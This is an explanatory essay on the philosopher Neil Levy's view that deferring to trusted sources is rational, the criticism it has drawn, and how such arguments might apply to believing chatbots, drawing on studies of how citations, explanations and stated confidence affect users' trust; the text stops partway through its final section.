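# Neil Levy on deference to AI systems as sources of knowledge

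## Why does Levy think most human knowledge rests on deference?

Neil Levy is a philosopher at Macquarie University in Australia and at the University of Oxford. He argues that people get almost all of their knowledge from others they have reason to trust, and that it is rational to do so.

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything people tell us, in speech or in writing. Someone defers when she believes something because a source says so, without assessing the evidence herself. Deference has a poor reputation. Immanuel Kant summed up the Enlightenment as the courage to use one's own understanding (Levy grants that Kant's full view was subtler), and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, has the motto *Nullius in verba* ("take no one's word for it"). Levy thinks this is bad advice. The old dispute now also applies to chatbots, which are built on AI systems that have learned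 to produce text from large amounts of existing text. People ask them questions and often cannot check the answers. Levy built his case mainly around human speakers and institutions, though, and how far it extends beyond them depends on exactly what it requires of a source.

Levy argues that people believe what they do largely on the word of others they trust, and that it is rational of them to do so. He made the case at length in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), a book about why people reject climate science, vaccines and evolution. He restated it in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Philosophy of Education*, where he calls both claims banal.

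### What nobody can check alone

Deference is easiest to see in laypeople. A layperson who believes that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine prevents far more illness than it causes has not gathered the data that would show this and could not do so.

Scientists also depend on deference, even within their own fields. Levy cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who in 1985 described a physics paper with ninety-nine authors. They had divided the work, and one subgroup spent sixty person-years on its share. None of the other authors could have redone that share to check it, because they lacked the time and most of them probably lacked the skill. So each of the ninety-nine put their name to a result that they accepted partly on their colleagues' word. Teams have since grown, and Levy mentions a paper on the Higgs boson with more than 5,000 authors.

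Scientists also depend on others for their tools and methods. Few neuroscientists could build or repair the scanners they use, and they rely on physicists and mathematicians for the algorithms that turn blood-oxygen signals into images of the brain. Laboratory researchers follow established protocols without knowing whether every step matters. A specialist in ancient climates may need a sea ice expert to interpret her own data. No single climate scientist can personally check all the evidence that human activity is heating the planet.

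Scientists also defer to machines. In 1985 a British Antarctic Survey team reported a hole in the ozone layer, and other researchers doubted it, partly because a NASA satellite had apparently detected nothing unusual. The physicist Richard Stolarski rechecked the satellite data and found that the instrument had picked up the low readings. Its software had discarded them as outliers because scientists had built into it a theory that ruled such readings out. Many of the people who used the data had no idea that the software corrected it. Levy does not attribute this to carelessness, because instruments glitch and researchers need software that throws out bad readings, which requires them to trust a theory that somebody else built into it.

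Levy thinks ordinary knowledge also rests on deference. People know where and when they were born, and who their parents are, because someone told them. A resident of Birmingham can see the streets around her, but she needs testimony to know that she is in Birmingham, or that Birmingham is in England. Political opinions rest almost entirely on testimony. A voter may back a party because it promises to cut immigration and because she thinks immigration causes the housing crisis. She has taken the promise, the causal claim and the existence of the crisis on trust.

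All this shows that people defer and have no real alternative, but not yet that deferring is rational, since a person might have no choice but to rely on bad evidence.

### Why deferring can be a way of following the evidence

Levy appeals to higher-order evidence to close that gap. This is evidence about how good some evidence or some source is. Temperature records and ice cores are first-order evidence about the climate. The number of climate scientists who agree, and their credentials, are higher-order evidence. Levy holds that people who change their minds because of higher-order evidence are responding to real evidence, and that psychologists and philosophers who call them irrational have overlooked it.

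Levy uses the term "higher-order evidence" more broadly than usual. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, mostly apply it where someone already has first-order evidence and then learns something about how well she has handled it, as when a friend adds up the same bill and gets a different total. A person who defers may have no first-order evidence at all. In *Response to Commentators*, his 2023 reply to a symposium on the book, Levy admits that his usage is non-standard and defends it with the example of a restaurant recommendation. If I recommend a restaurant to you, I give you evidence that my own evidence favours it, even if you know nothing else about the food. The defence seems fair, and the label matters little because the argument requires only that a credible person's word raises the probability of what she asserts.

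Levy thinks deference is directly rational, because the cues people respond to are evidence for the belief they form. This is a stronger claim than calling deference ecologically rational, the term psychologists use for a mental shortcut that tends to produce right answers in its setting, however it does so. A standard example of such a shortcut is guessing that the more familiar of two foreign cities is the larger. On Levy's view, someone can defer rationally and still be wrong, since evidence can mislead.

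There is a condition. Levy says that relying on testimony is entirely rational "so long as we remain sensitive to evidence of unreliability", and he lists three things that people track:

- competence: children and adults alike prefer informants who seem to know what they are talking about;
- benevolence: they prefer informants who share their values and wish them well, because such people are less likely to exploit them;
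- plausibility: they prefer claims that fit with what they already believe.

Levy thinks that trying to assess the arguments for oneself is more dangerous than it looks when the question is hard. In the book he describes seeing an advertisement for a volume by Rex Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science, has published in reputable journals, and denies that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Levy could barely understand Fleming's central claim about radiation, and he guesses that rebutting it would take him hundreds of hours even if he knew the mathematics. The philosopher Quassim Cassam had argued that people who refuse to engage with such arguments lose their right to be confident. Levy thinks that amateurs who engage with them are more likely to lose knowledge than those who ignore them.

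General cleverness does not help much either. The writer Naomi Wolf misread the words "death recorded" in nineteenth-century court records as meaning that courts were executing men for sodomy, when the phrase marked a nominal sentence with no execution. She made this mistake even though she was working from her own Oxford doctoral thesis and a prominent lawyer had checked her reading of the law. Levy concludes that non-experts do better to rely on credentials and the consensus of a discipline.

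### Bad beliefs in a polluted environment

If deference explains knowledge, it should also explain error, which is where Levy's view becomes controversial. He calls a belief bad when it conflicts with overwhelming evidence or expert consensus and the believer could easily have known that it does. His standard examples are climate denial and the belief that vaccines cause autism. Levy thinks most people with such beliefs reason about as well as anyone else, whereas the usual explanations are that they bend the evidence towards what suits them or have intellectual vices such as gullibility and closed-mindedness. He compares them to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

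A conservative American may hear from politicians and commentators that climate change is a hoax. They share her values, so she has reason to think them benevolent, and their roles suggest competence. Her friends agree with them, or at least carry on without worrying. Her neighbour who accepts the science usually cannot assess it either, and simply trusts different people. The problem lies in the epistemic environment, meaning the sources, institutions and signs of trustworthiness among which people form beliefs. Levy calls it epistemic pollution when features of that environment make unreliable sources look reliable, or reliable ones look unreliable.

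The evidence for this is consistent with Levy's view but doesn't establish it. One experiment that he cites, from 2003, found that people's attitudes to a welfare policy depended more on whether House Democrats or House Republicans supported it than on what the policy contained. This could reflect partisan bias, or sensible people trusting their party to have read the details. Levy complains that experiments on bias rarely allow for what participants already believe about who is trustworthy, but he accepts that nobody has a decisive way to tell the two explanations apart.

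Bizarre beliefs are a harder problem for Levy, and he deals with them partly by doubting that many people hold them. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from the literature and a seventh they had invented, in which the Canadian military was breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. Of those who endorsed it, 56 per cent also agreed both that 5G networks spread the coronavirus and that the virus does not exist. Levy infers that many of these respondents were not sincere. That leaves him with fewer strange beliefs to explain, but it gives no evidence on whether the sincere believers are rational.

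If people reason well from bad inputs, training them to reason doesn't address the problem. Courses in critical thinking teach students to spot fallacies and biases, but Levy cites only limited evidence that they improve reasoning outside the classroom. He sees a deeper problem, which is that a course doesn't enable people to check difficult claims alone, and they can already check the easy ones without it. Teaching intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness has a similar problem, because an unreliable source can look trustworthy even to an intelligent and virtuous person.

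Levy mainly wants to improve the environment in which people form beliefs, by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts, loosening the tie between scientific claims and party loyalty, and above all making institutions deserve trust. Distrust of official health advice is highest among groups with the worst health outcomes, some of whom doctors have neglected or used in unethical experiments. Levy regards their distrust as a reasonable response to that record. He gives education a smaller role and would have students practise arguing with one another, because only about 10 per cent of people solve the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, when working alone, compared with 70 per cent in groups.

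Levy accepts most of the view's unwelcome implications. In his replies to the symposium, he accepts that a white supremacist ideology can be rational for an ordinary person whose society's authorities all endorse it. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023), in *What is left of irrationality?*, objected that deference is something people actively do, and that Levy overlooks this. They also pointed out that, on his account, only luck separates a person with reliable sources from a person without them, and he agreed.

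### Simpson and Handfield's objection

The philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield also want to repair the epistemic environment first, but in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025) they reject the theory of rationality on which Levy bases this aim. They object to a passage in which he recommends "relatively unquestioning deference to authoritative sources because they're authoritative", and not because the person deferring has assessed their expertise. If such deference is enough, they argue, the standard for rationality is too low, because a man who dismisses climate science because his favourite podcaster does would count as rational.

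Simpson and Handfield support the point with a story. A doomsday cult has a clever, charismatic leader, and many smart people defer to him. When the date he set for the end of the world passes, he offers an explanation and a new date a year away. One uneasy follower asks another apparently credible person, who tells her she has joined a cult. Both advisers have what Simpson and Handfield call the markers of expertise, the outward signs that a novice can read. She cannot judge their reasoning directly, because the leader may support his new date with astronomy she does not understand. The advice to defer to authorities because they are authorities therefore does not help her choose between them. Yet she can tell that the leader's explanation does not make sense, and she ought to stop believing him. Simpson and Handfield say that people make this sort of judgement fairly often, and that communities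 benefit when they do.

They also complain that cleaning up the environment requires someone to decide which sources deserve a prominent place in it, and that person can't do so by deferring uncritically.

In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies that his critics have his view badly wrong, partly because he presented it confusingly. They had charged him with treating deference as rational because it lets human groups accumulate knowledge. He denies this, and the book supports his denial, since it separates what is useful from what is a direct response to evidence. He notes that for most of history, patients who deferred to doctors got no closer to the truth about treatment but were almost certainly rational to defer.

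Levy also denies having defended uncritical deference. He says people already filter what they hear for competence, motive and plausibility, using abilities that develop normally in childhood, which is why he sees so little to gain from training them in virtue. His reply is less convincing here because it does not address the "relatively unquestioning" passage, which does seem to support Simpson and Handfield's reading.

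In the cult case, Levy agrees that people should notice signs of unreliability, but he rejects a rule telling listeners to discount testimony heavily whenever they think they have caught the speaker making excuses after the fact. Climate sceptics believe they caught scientists doing this when they switched from "global warming" to "climate change". Levy thinks a layperson who believes she has found an expert out should usually suspect herself, and should never settle the matter without help from someone who has the expertise. This is a good objection to the rule, but it is less clear what it means for the cult follower, and Levy does not say outright what she should conclude. She has roughly followed his advice by asking an outsider, but she still has to decide whether to believe the outsider or the cult.

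The 2026 article does not cite Simpson and Handfield, but it replaces "relatively unquestioning" with a condition about sensitivity to evidence of unreliability. Read literally, this meets their charge, because a title or a following is not enough, and a follower who paid no attention to a failed prophecy would break the condition. But Levy adds in brackets that people ordinarily satisfy the condition, and he thinks that most people with bad beliefs satisfy it too, so it will not rule out much. People also apply the three tests by their own judgment. To a committed follower, the leader seems competent and kind, and after some years in the group his claims may well seem plausible. She can be sensitive to evidence of unreliability and still keep deferring to him. Levy could consistently say that she is then rational but mistaken. That would leave open the question raised by the cult case, which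 is how much evidence against a source should be enough to end deference while the source keeps its credentials.

On who should make the repairs, Levy holds that experts should defer widely and dissent only within the narrow area they really know. This works for a glaciologist correcting another glaciologist, but less well for an editor or official who has to choose between whole institutions, because that choice rarely falls within anyone's speciality.

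Levy seems to have changed his view on education. In the 2025 reply he wrote that people do not need to be taught about the features that make testimony reliable. A year later he wrote that educators can and should teach which cues to rely on when deciding whom to trust, and why those cues are the right ones. Simpson and Handfield had asked for little more than this. They wanted some help for individuals, with most of the effort going into the environment.

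## When would it be rational, on Levy's view, to believe a chatbot?

Levy does not seem to have published a paper on whether people should believe chatbots. His writing on AI mostly concerns academic work, including whether an AI system could count as an author, which he discusses in the 2025 article *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. An answer therefore has to draw on his blog posts and his general account of testimony.

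### Levy on writing and thinking with AI

In *AI As A Writing Tool*, a 2023 blog post, Levy considered several academics' proposal for using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models would write literature reviews and other routine parts of a paper, while humans did the creative work of forming and testing hypotheses. Levy was sympathetic because he accepts what he calls extended cognition, the idea that people do much of their thinking with the help of things outside their heads. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who insisted that his notes on paper were the work itself and not just a record of it. Levy distinguishes this idea from the stronger claim that a smartphone could literally be part of someone's mind.

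Levy worried that the routine work is hard to separate from the creative work. When he rewrites a summary of ideas he thought he knew well, he sometimes notices a connection he had missed, or finds that a point was never clear, and his hypothesis changes as a result. Reviewing a literature also teaches a researcher how to find her way around one, a skill she can use in other debates. Levy suspects that established academics lose less by handing this work over than people who have yet to learn it. Even so, he expected the technology's benefits to be much greater than its harms. He was "pretty unconcerned" by apocalyptic scenarios and worried more about jobs, especially those that require the most training. By June 2024 he was more guarded, writing in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that it was probably too soon to judge whether the experts who predict an AI catastrophe are responding to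 good evidence.

Little of this requires believing a chatbot. A philosopher who asks one to summarise papers she has already read may lose some practice, but she doesn't have to take its word for anything. In his own experiment, Levy likewise used Quillbot, an AI writing tool, to take a second look at the post, whose prose he could judge perfectly well himself. He rejected almost all of its stylistic suggestions, though several made him think he ought to rephrase the passage.

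Levy gives some reason to think that the loss of skill doesn't make deference irrational. *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, his post from around the end of 2023, discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Lynch in which people depend on networked information systems even more than they do now, and the systems suddenly fail. Levy doubts that people would be safe if they handed over only narrow skills, such as reading Sanskrit, and kept their general-purpose ones, because he thinks this overestimates what general-purpose skills can do. The Franklin expedition starved in an area that the local Netsilik people regarded as rich in resources. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition died because they did not know how to prepare the nardoo plant for eating. The explorers may have been as intelligent as anyone, but they lacked what other people had learned over generations. Levy suggests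 that people should build redundancy into the networks they rely on instead of trying to rely on them less. He leaves open whether some capacities matter for a person's autonomy even if she could get by without them.

If Levy's account of deference applies to chatbots, which is an inference, it may still be rational for a person to accept a chatbot's answer to a question she can no longer answer unaided. Having no other source, or losing the ability to notice the chatbot's errors, would be a more serious problem, because Levy makes the rationality of deference depend on that ability.

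### Deferring without being able to check

A comment beneath *AI As A Writing Tool* proposes a stricter rule, though it is not clear that Levy wrote the comment. The commenter was impressed by ChatGPT's summaries but thought people could rely on it only when they could check it, because language models tend to hallucinate, or produce false statements that look like true ones. The commenter expected a solution fairly soon.

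The rule, whoever wrote it, fits badly with Levy's account of testimony because it would rule out most of what people know. It would also rule out much of science, since even a paper's lead authors may be unable to assess some of its analyses, as Levy notes in *AI Authorship* (2024).

Alberto Giubilini, a colleague of Levy's at Oxford, described a similar worry on the university's Practical Ethics blog as one possible reason for saying that we cannot trust AI. The worry is that AI gets things wrong too often, and that a user can't tell whether it is wrong without doing the research she wanted it to do for her. A patient who can't read an electrocardiogram can't catch a mistake in her cardiologist's reading either, but she may have what Levy calls higher-order evidence, such as knowing that the doctor is qualified and that a second doctor agrees. The worry counts against chatbots in particular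 only if users lack such evidence about them or the evidence is unfavourable.

Levy's premises seem to imply different conditions for rational belief and for knowledge. A user is rational to believe a chatbot if she has evidence that it is likely to be right on questions of that sort, and if she would notice and respond to signs that it wasn't. She does not need to be able to verify the claim. For her belief to be knowledge, the chatbot must also actually be reliable. Patients in earlier centuries rationally trusted doctors who were not reliable, so their beliefs were rational but were not knowledge. Someone who believed an early chatbot's invented reference could have been in the same position, provided she had good reason to think the chatbot reliable and had heard nothing about hallucination. Once she had heard about it, she could not rationally ignore this evidence of unreliability.

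The commenter's rule can be made consistent with this. If nothing about an answer or its topic helps a user tell good answers from bad ones, and she knows that a fair number are bad, checking may be her only safeguard. The rule would then be a stopgap for the chatbots of 2023 rather than a general condition on deference. The commenter had used the free ChatGPT and Bard of that year, which are poor evidence of how the models of late 2026 perform. Even an up-to-date error rate would not by itself show whether users still need the rule. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be a bad source for someone whose questions mostly fall among the other 5 per cent. A less accurate one could serve her well if she could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

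### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Other philosophers have written directly about deference to AI. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when people should defer to an AI system instead of human experts. Most of his examples are specialised systems, such as those that look for disease in medical scans, but he states his conclusions for AI in general.

Lange argues that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities". He borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Roughly, a source is an epistemic authority for someone in a given domain if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach her goals there, such as having true beliefs, and if it can do this because it is in a much better position than she is. Authority in this sense is relative, so a medical student could be an authority for her grandfather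 without being an expert. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which might exclude AI systems altogether. Lange instead finds it so compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities that he takes this as a reason to reject the requirement. This won't persuade anyone who accepts the requirement, because she can say that the systems are merely good instruments. But people have good reason to believe a thermometer's reading too, so the dispute makes little difference to what a user should believe.

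The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that once a user has found an authority, its judgment should replace her own reasons, a view known as preemption. The main argument for it, which Lange traces to Zagzebski and Joseph Raz, is based on track records. Suppose a source is right more often than you are in some domain. Whenever you let your own reasons pull you away from its judgment, you are using a less reliable method, and over many questions you will make more mistakes. Even a compromise between its judgment and yours risks lowering your accuracy, so you should adopt the source's judgment. The argument looks especially strong for AI, since some systems in narrow domains are very accurate and don't get tired.

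Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks the standard objections to it are more serious when the authority is an AI system. One is that an authority can miss something the layperson knows. A patient may be taking a herbal remedy that isn't in her records, but if an AI system has an impressive track record, she may assume that it has already allowed for anything she could add. Another is that people who preempt can get stuck in a community with bad authorities, like the cult follower in Simpson and Handfield's story. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because algorithms can also shape what people see, and because AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. The third is that people give up their own grounds for a belief and may get none in return. If a doctor adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it depended on, and stops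 considering her own medical reasons, she is left with a diagnosis she doesn't understand.

These last two objections apply less clearly to chatbots than to systems that return only a label or a score, because a chatbot will usually give reasons when asked and often adds qualifications. Whether that helps depends on how good the reasons are and whether the qualifications accompany the mistaken claims.

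Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the output of an AI authority is a weighty reason that the user should combine with her own. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit her deference if any of these conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors;
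- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it;
- she has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not take into account.

Otherwise she defers.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user adopts the verdict if none of the conditions holds. The first three conditions are about whether the source deserves deference, and a defender of preemption could accept something like them, since preemption is meant only for genuine authorities. The main disagreement is over the last condition, that the user's own evidence about the question counts against the verdict.

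Lange claims several advantages for the rule. It gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't rest on moral values, because somebody has to notice when one of the conditions holds. It also explains why it can be rational to distrust a system that has not proved reliable. He adds that the rule would help experts keep their skills, since they would have to stay alert, but he offers no evidence, and the claim seems optimistic. A radiologist who finds a reason to overrule the system in one scan out of two hundred may not get much practice from the other 199.

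Levy thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring to it. He says medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote, but only the first requirement is about accuracy. A general-purpose chatbot is especially hard to validate for a specific domain, because people ask it about almost anything.

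Levy's position seems closer to the total evidence view, though this too is an inference. He holds that a credible person's word is evidence, and evidence for a claim doesn't normally cancel a person's other evidence. He also thinks people are right to filter testimony by how well it fits what they already believe, which they could not do if they set those beliefs aside. His condition about sensitivity to unreliability serves much the same purpose as Lange's first three conditions.

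On hard questions, though, his distrust of amateur assessment brings his advice close to preemption, and he would probably narrow Lange's last condition. A patient's knowledge of what she took this morning should count against a diagnosis that overlooks it, but her own attempt to rebut the pharmacology should not. This is consistent, because people should give little weight to reasons they are bad at assessing, and a user who gives her own reasons very little weight will nearly always end up with the authority's answer.

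### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on knowing when to defer. A user answering a series of yes/no questions is right 60 per cent of the time on her own. A chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar topics and 50 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and the two kinds of topic are equally common.

| What the user does | Answers she gets right |
|---|---|
| Never defers | 60% |
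| Always defers | 70% |
| Defers on familiar topics only, and always knows which they are | 75% |
| Defers on topics she takes to be familiar, but is only guessing | 65% |

If she always defers, she gets the average of 90 and 50, which is 70. If she defers only on familiar topics and uses her own judgment on the rest, she gets the average of 90 and 60, which is 75. The track-record argument for preemption therefore fails in this case, because she does better by ignoring the chatbot half the time than by always deferring to it, even though its overall record is better than hers.

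The last row shows why she shouldn't try this without the skill it requires. If she sorts each kind of topic correctly with probability *q*, she gets 0.55 + 0.2*q* of the answers right. When *q* is 0.75, this equals the 70 per cent she would get by always deferring, and when *q* is lower, she does worse. The threshold is this high because wrongly rejecting the chatbot hurts her more than wrongly accepting its answer. If she rejects it on a familiar topic, her chance of being right falls from 90 per cent to 60, while accepting its answer on an unfamiliar topic lowers her chance only from 60 to 50. She should overrule the chatbot only when she is more than 75 per cent confident that the topic is unfamiliar.

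This supports Levy's view that a vague suspicion is a poor reason to rely on one's own judgment, but the result depends on the numbers. If the chatbot repeats popular misconceptions on unfamiliar topics and is right on only 40 per cent of those topics, she would be right 65 per cent of the time by always deferring. She could do better by sorting just over 60 per cent of topics correctly.

The example also shows a drawback of the commenter's rule. If she relies on the chatbot only when she can check its answers, her accuracy stays at 60 per cent on the questions she can't check, which is worse than if she deferred blindly. However, she has to answer every question in the example, whereas real users can often leave one open. On a topic she knows is unfamiliar, the chatbot's answer is no better than a coin toss, so it gives her no evidence, and on Levy's view she would have no reason to believe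 it.

Preemption and the total evidence view usually lead to the same answers here. Suppose that on a familiar topic the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and the user 60 per cent, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the chatbot is right is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86 per cent. If they agree, it is about 93 per cent. She should accept the chatbot's answer in both cases, and weighing her own opinion only affects how confident she should be. But if the question is about her own street, she is right 95 per cent of the time. When she and the chatbot disagree about that, there is a 68 per cent chance that she is right, so she should keep her own answer. A defender of preemption can fairly reply that the chatbot is not an authority for her on that subject, but to use this reply she has to compare the chatbot's reliability with her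 own on each kind of question, and she cannot do that by deferring.

Real users may not be able to sort topics as well as the example requires. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveyed the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argued that chatbots present a new kind of challenge.

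## What signs can people use to judge whether a chatbot is reliable?

Levy says non-experts should decide which human experts to believe by checking whether they have the right credentials, the right education and a record of publication, and whether they are in a position to report the consensus of a discipline. He thinks experts deserve belief when they represent a discipline whose members criticise one another's work, and when they are reporting something the discipline has settled. Credentials and publications help because they suggest that someone has been through this process. He thinks experts are often cleverer than other people, "but not by all that much", and that this isn't why they deserve belief.

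Levy gives no weight to clever answers to "gotcha" questions, skill in debate, or a ready stock of facts and figures. An expert is reliable because of the work that she and many other people have done, and a debate doesn't show whether they did it. Most of Levy's own markers of reliability can also mislead, as they do with Rex Fleming, a well-credentialed climate sceptic whose argument Levy could barely follow. A layperson's only reason not to believe Fleming is the consensus of climate scientists.

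### Which markers have a counterpart

Levy does not apply his markers to chatbots, so this comparison is an inference. Test results are the nearest thing a chatbot has to a credential, since researchers routinely give chatbots exam questions. But exams are informative about people partly because someone who can answer the questions can usually do related things too. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn against assuming this of AI. A system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly with rarer diseases or with images from a different population. A test result is therefore good evidence about questions like those in the test, but weaker evidence about anything else.

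A chatbot's track record on a topic is a rough equivalent of an expert's publication record. Users can learn it from experience, but only if they find out when the chatbot was wrong. Lack and colleagues give the example of an AI-enabled washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to discount the estimate because she can see when the washing finishes. But someone who asks a chatbot about a point of tax law may never learn whether the answer was right. Magnus adds that developers keep changing their models, so a track record may describe a system that no longer exists.

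Reporting a consensus is the most promising sign, because a source can do this without belonging to the discipline, as a good textbook does. Levy wants students to learn that some scientific claims are much more secure than others. Evolution is as well established as the date the First World War ended, an asteroid very probably killed the dinosaurs, and there is no consensus on what explains consciousness. Users could apply the same scale to a chatbot's answers and believe it more readily about evolution than about consciousness. This helps little if the chatbot is their only guide to how settled a question is, but they could check its answers against the sources it cites or against a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

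Chatbots have no useful counterpart to a person's education as a sign of reliability. Developers train chatbots on large amounts of text, much of which they do not disclose. Magnus thinks that even a user who knew all the details could not use them to work out how likely an answer was to be true.

### Magnus's five strategies

The most obvious way people judge claims they find online is to trust established authorities. Magnus says a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it produces text without regard to whether it is true and models only what people say, with no independent connection to the world. He imagines that a language model trained on chess commentary as well as game records might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Researchers who trained a model only on records of Othello games found that it had formed an internal representation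 of the board, which seems to count against his view. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also learned from discussions of the game's history and of Shakespeare's *Othello*, and any of this could affect its next move.

People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn the subject while learning to talk about it. This connection doesn't hold for chatbots, which can imitate the style whether or not the content is right.

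Checking plausibility helps readers reject absurd answers, such as ChatGPT's claim to Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But Magnus argues that a plausible answer deserves little trust, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish its assertions from its guesses.

Another strategy, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on things you know before trusting it on things you don't. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where yours did. But ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then go wrong about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. The last strategy is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than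 asking once, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot.

Magnus does not claim to prove that nobody can trust a chatbot, since there may be other strategies and people can combine the ones he discusses. His argument about authority is the least convincing. He says he believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no concern for truth either. A source's indifference to truth matters to a user only if it leads to errors she can't anticipate. His argument about calibration is stronger because it needs only the premise that a chatbot's errors are scattered unpredictably. However, his main evidence for that premise is ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and later models may behave differently.

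He also seems too pessimistic about asking the same chatbot again. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One person noticed that it had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer. If a chatbot contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a chatbot can repeat a mistake, but some participants still became more confident when they saw them.

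Chatbots that cite real sources weaken Magnus's case further. He held that genuine citation requires looking things up in a database, which the ChatGPT in his examples could not do. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had received a ChatGPT response stating that the cases were in legal databases. A chatbot that searches the web can link the user to a page with an author and a publisher, where the familiar strategies work again. This helps only if the page supports the answer and the user looks at it.

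### Links

People seem to treat links as a sign of reliability whether or not they look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten of their own questions to a website that answered using ChatGPT. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

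Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that came with citations, and checking only meant hovering over a citation to see the web address. When they did this with random links, they trusted the answer about as much as people who had seen no links (7.55 compared with 7.73). Seeing the address may have cancelled the trust that citations added, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The researchers had chosen the valid links by putting each finished answer into a Google search and attaching the top results, so even these links were not the sources of the answers.

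Kim and colleagues tested whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions, each with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta. They did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to real and mostly accurate web pages, some with both, and some with neither.

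| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but the benefit was small. With links alone, people got about 53 per cent of the answers right overall, the best of the four results but barely better than chance. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even those who opened one got the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't.

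On Levy's view, it can be rational to treat a link as evidence of a good answer if answers with links are usually better. Random links would then be a small example of epistemic pollution, because they make an answer look better supported than it is. Unlike a forged degree, a bad link is often easy to expose.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

Explanations made Kim and colleagues' participants more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They helped participants resist wrong answers mainly when the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. Only three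 of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

The value of an explanation also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the agreement rates in the table stayed the same, people would do better with links alone than with explanations alone when the chatbot was right half the time. If it was right nine times in ten, they would do slightly better with explanations alone (72 per cent compared with 69), because encouraging people to agree with a usually reliable source tends to make them more accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people can spot errors than of whether they trust chatbots too much in ordinary use.

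Many recent models produce step-by-step text, known as chain-of-thought, before they answer, and chatbots often show users a version of it. Lack and colleagues argue that this text may not describe how the model reached its answer, and that it makes the model look as if it thinks the way a person does. In their view, this makes the model seem like something one could defer to. They don't claim that it necessarily increases deference, because people defer when they also believe the model knows more than they do. They conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for their reasons.

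This paper makes an argument and presents no new data. Some of the evidence it cites comes from medicine, including skin diagnosis experiments in which laypeople who saw AI explanations followed wrong advice more readily than experienced doctors did. It also cites Ding and colleagues as evidence that people trust random explanations, but their study tested random links. Kim and colleagues' results support the worry that explanations make wrong answers more convincing. Those results also give a reason not to hide explanations altogether, since users can't notice a contradiction in reasoning they never see.

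### How sure the chatbot sounds

A human expert can help a listener by saying how sure she is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots' answers do the same. The 301 participants each saw answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each one was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

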